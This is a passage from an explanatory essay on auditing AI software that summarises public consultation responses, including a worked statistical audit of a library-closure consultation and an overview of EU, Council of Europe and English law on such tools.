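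Weinberg suggests that organisers and independent auditors use AI to compare what people said with later decisions and record which contributions officials used or discarded. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) applies a similar idea to the US Environmental Protection Agency, using GPT-5 to extract individual obligations from proposed and final rules and match them with public comments. This lets outsiders examine an agency's responsiveness without its cooperation, although the paper acknowledges that the model's labels may be biased. A rule may also change after a comment for unrelated reasons.

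People also need a way to challenge the result. Weinberg calls for accessible redress for anyone who believes the software misrepresented their contribution. The OECD reports that 53% of the national AI strategies in a 2022 review proposed concrete oversight or redress mechanisms. But it also reports that governments often lack practical guidance on using AI in citizen participation.

Correcting one label among 10,000 changes a percentage by only a hundredth of a point, so an authority could resolve every complaint and leave the result almost unchanged. It should therefore follow each successful complaint with a search for similar mistakes. If 30 people complain that the software classified "I'd support this if the buses ran" as support, the authority should find every response with that meaning and recount them. Someone outside the department should handle disputes, and the authority should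 wait until they are settled before making its decision. These measures reduce the software's unchecked influence, but they limit post-rationalisation only where officials have relied on the mistaken figure.

### A worked audit

Suppose a council receives 10,000 responses to a plan to close a library, and its software reports that 12% of them object that elderly residents couldn't reach the next nearest library. Independent auditors read 400 randomly chosen responses without seeing the software's labels and find the objection in 80 of them, or 20%.

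A random sample rarely matches the whole exactly, so the auditors calculate a margin of error. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 400) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. The true figure, by the auditors' definition, is therefore probably between about 16% and 24%. The software's 12% is well below this range, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap. The software counted 1,200 people who raised the objection, but the best estimate is 2,000.

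The software might be wrong, or the auditors might be using a broader definition of the objection. To find out, they can compare the labels on the same 400 responses.

| | Auditors found the objection | Auditors didn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 44 | 4 |
| Software didn't find it | 36 | 316 |

The auditors agreed with the software in 44 of the 48 cases where it reported the objection, but it missed 36 of the 80 responses in which they found it. They should read those 36 again. If most contain a remark like "my mother can't walk that far", the software probably failed to recognise an indirect way of making the point. If they only mention elderly people in passing, the auditors' definition may be too broad. Ideally, two people would have labelled every response separately under a written definition, so that the council could also see how often they disagreed.

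A sample of 400 is much less informative about rare views. Weinberg imagines a transport consultation in which 200 of 10,000 people raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood. A random 400 would include only about eight of them, and the margin of error on that 2% would be about 1.4 points. The auditors would probably notice if the software had dropped the concern completely, but they couldn't be sure whether it had missed half of the responses that raised it. To check that, they would need an extra sample from that neighbourhood, or of responses in a particular language.

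This audit wouldn't be expensive. Two people spending two minutes each on every response would need about 27 hours in total. The OECD also counts delay in adopting AI as a risk, since authorities with little money may hold fewer consultations without it. Safeguards that cost more than the software saves could have the same effect.

An audit mainly protects against the slow loss of influence that occurs when officials trust an inaccurate summary. It becomes a formality if the council chooses a friendly auditor, provides the sample itself or receives the report after the vote. Weinberg recommends making a meaningful audit a condition of renewing the supplier's contract, which gives the supplier a reason to cooperate.

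The audit can't show whether the council had already decided to close the library. The same table could come from a council that was open to persuasion but had poor software, or from one that had signed a contract six months earlier to sell the building. If the council corrects the figure to 20% and still closes the library, the audit doesn't show whether the council weighed the objection. An investigator would need the dated drafts, the messages between officials and any sale contract to find out. An audit of the software could easily make a predetermined decision more credible, because the council could truthfully say that independent experts had verified its consultation.

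### What European law requires

European law requires little of consultation tools. The EU's AI Act imposes its most demanding duties on "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, explains that under the draft official guidelines, a system falls into this election-related category only if someone specifically intends it to influence voters and people are directly exposed to its output.

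Software that sorts consultation responses would not normally count as high-risk. The closest official example is in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, which excludes systems that research agencies use to collect, analyse and present information objectively, provided the systems aren't intended to influence elections. By contrast, a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters to support a policy is high-risk. An AI mediator that a government used to sway voters before a referendum might therefore be covered, but one that swayed them by accident would not.

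Even for covered systems, the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament (2026) approved amendments in June that delayed them, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this category. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Some transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. People must know when they are dealing with an AI system, which would include a chatbot that interviews them for a consultation. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about a matter of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, and this would probably apply to a consultation summary. But *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* exempts text that has undergone "human review or editorial control" if someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing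 it. A department could argue that it needn't disclose the use of AI because an official had read and approved the summary. If that review was superficial, the summary could be published without a proper check and without the public knowing that AI wrote it.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and includes Britain, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must seek to prevent AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions and processes, and to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. These aims bear on both risks, but the convention largely lets each country choose its own measures. It doesn't require a government to publish its aggregation rule, to let participants correct a summary or to respond to what they said.

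The AI Act prohibits practices such as manipulative techniques and social scoring, but neither it nor the convention forbids a government from treating an AI-made judgement as binding. National law is more likely to prevent this. In England, for example, public bodies generally can't hand over a decision that Parliament has told them to make, and the Gunning principles require them to consider consultation responses conscientiously. A minister who promised to adopt whatever a model concluded would probably break both rules. Parliament could change this by passing a law that made the result binding.
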